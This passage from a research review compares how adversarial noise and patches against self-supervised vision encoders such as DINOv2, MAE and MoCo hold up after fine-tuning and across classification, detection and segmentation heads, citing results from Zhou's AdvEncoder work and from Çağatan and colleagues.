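| | MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| Through the classifier | DINOv2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| | MAE | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| | MSN | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

LoRA gives almost no protection. After full fine-tuning, most images are classified correctly despite the noise, although on MAE and MSN the attack through the classifier loses less of its effect than the attack on features. The table has no clean scores for the fine-tuned models, so the remaining damage can't be calculated exactly.

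Zhou and colleagues report the opposite. Their attack, AdvEncoder, stayed effective after they fully fine-tuned a MoCo v2+ encoder on four classification datasets. They reason that fine-tuning moves the boundaries between classes, so an image pushed just across one may be classified correctly again. AdvEncoder therefore tries to push images far from their original class. They describe this defence as fine-tuning on a small amount of data, so the encoder's weights may have changed less than those of Darknet-19 or DINOv2. They give the results only as a chart.

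Çağatan and colleagues ran new attacks on networks after fine-tuning them on other classification datasets. The backbones most vulnerable to universal noise on ImageNet were still the most vulnerable, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but for noise tailored to each image the correlation was only 0.12. Fine-tuning can evidently make a network either more or less robust to new attacks. In person detection, training the backbone along with the head increased the supervised model's loss under attack from 79% to 89% but reduced SwAV's from 76% to 72%. On VOC segmentation, frozen backbones generally did slightly better under attack.

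### Patches on one encoder with different heads

Zhou's team also ran one of the few tests of whether a patch trained through one head works against another. They trained Brown-style patches on six ImageNet encoders, each with an ImageNet classifier attached, then tested them against new classifiers on the same encoders for STL10, a ten-class dataset. The patches succeeded on 35 to 79% of images, depending on the encoder. AdvEncoder's patches, which the team made without any classifier, succeeded on 82 to 91%.

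This fits the idea that a patch made through one head may miss the directions that matter to another. But AdvEncoder also uses a generator network and alters fine texture, so the missing head isn't the only difference. The classifiers mislabelled 34 to 38% of STL10 images even without a patch. If those errors count as successful attacks, which the paper doesn't specify, Brown's patch had no effect on the weakest of the six.

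The main experiments cover only classification and image retrieval, but an appendix extends them to detection and segmentation. Zhou and colleagues took a ResNet-50 encoder trained with MoCo v2 and fine-tuned it on COCO as part of Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines each object it finds. They report that AdvEncoder succeeded on both tasks, but they again show the results only in a chart and don't say whether they used the patch or the noise.

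Of these studies, that appendix comes closest to testing one patch on a detector and a segmentation model with the same backbone. But the backbone was fine-tuned, and Mask R-CNN outlines only the objects it detects, so an object it misses gets neither a box nor an outline. A semantic segmentation head on a frozen backbone would have to label the object's pixels whether or not the detector found anything there, and none of these studies tests the same patch on both such a head and a detector.
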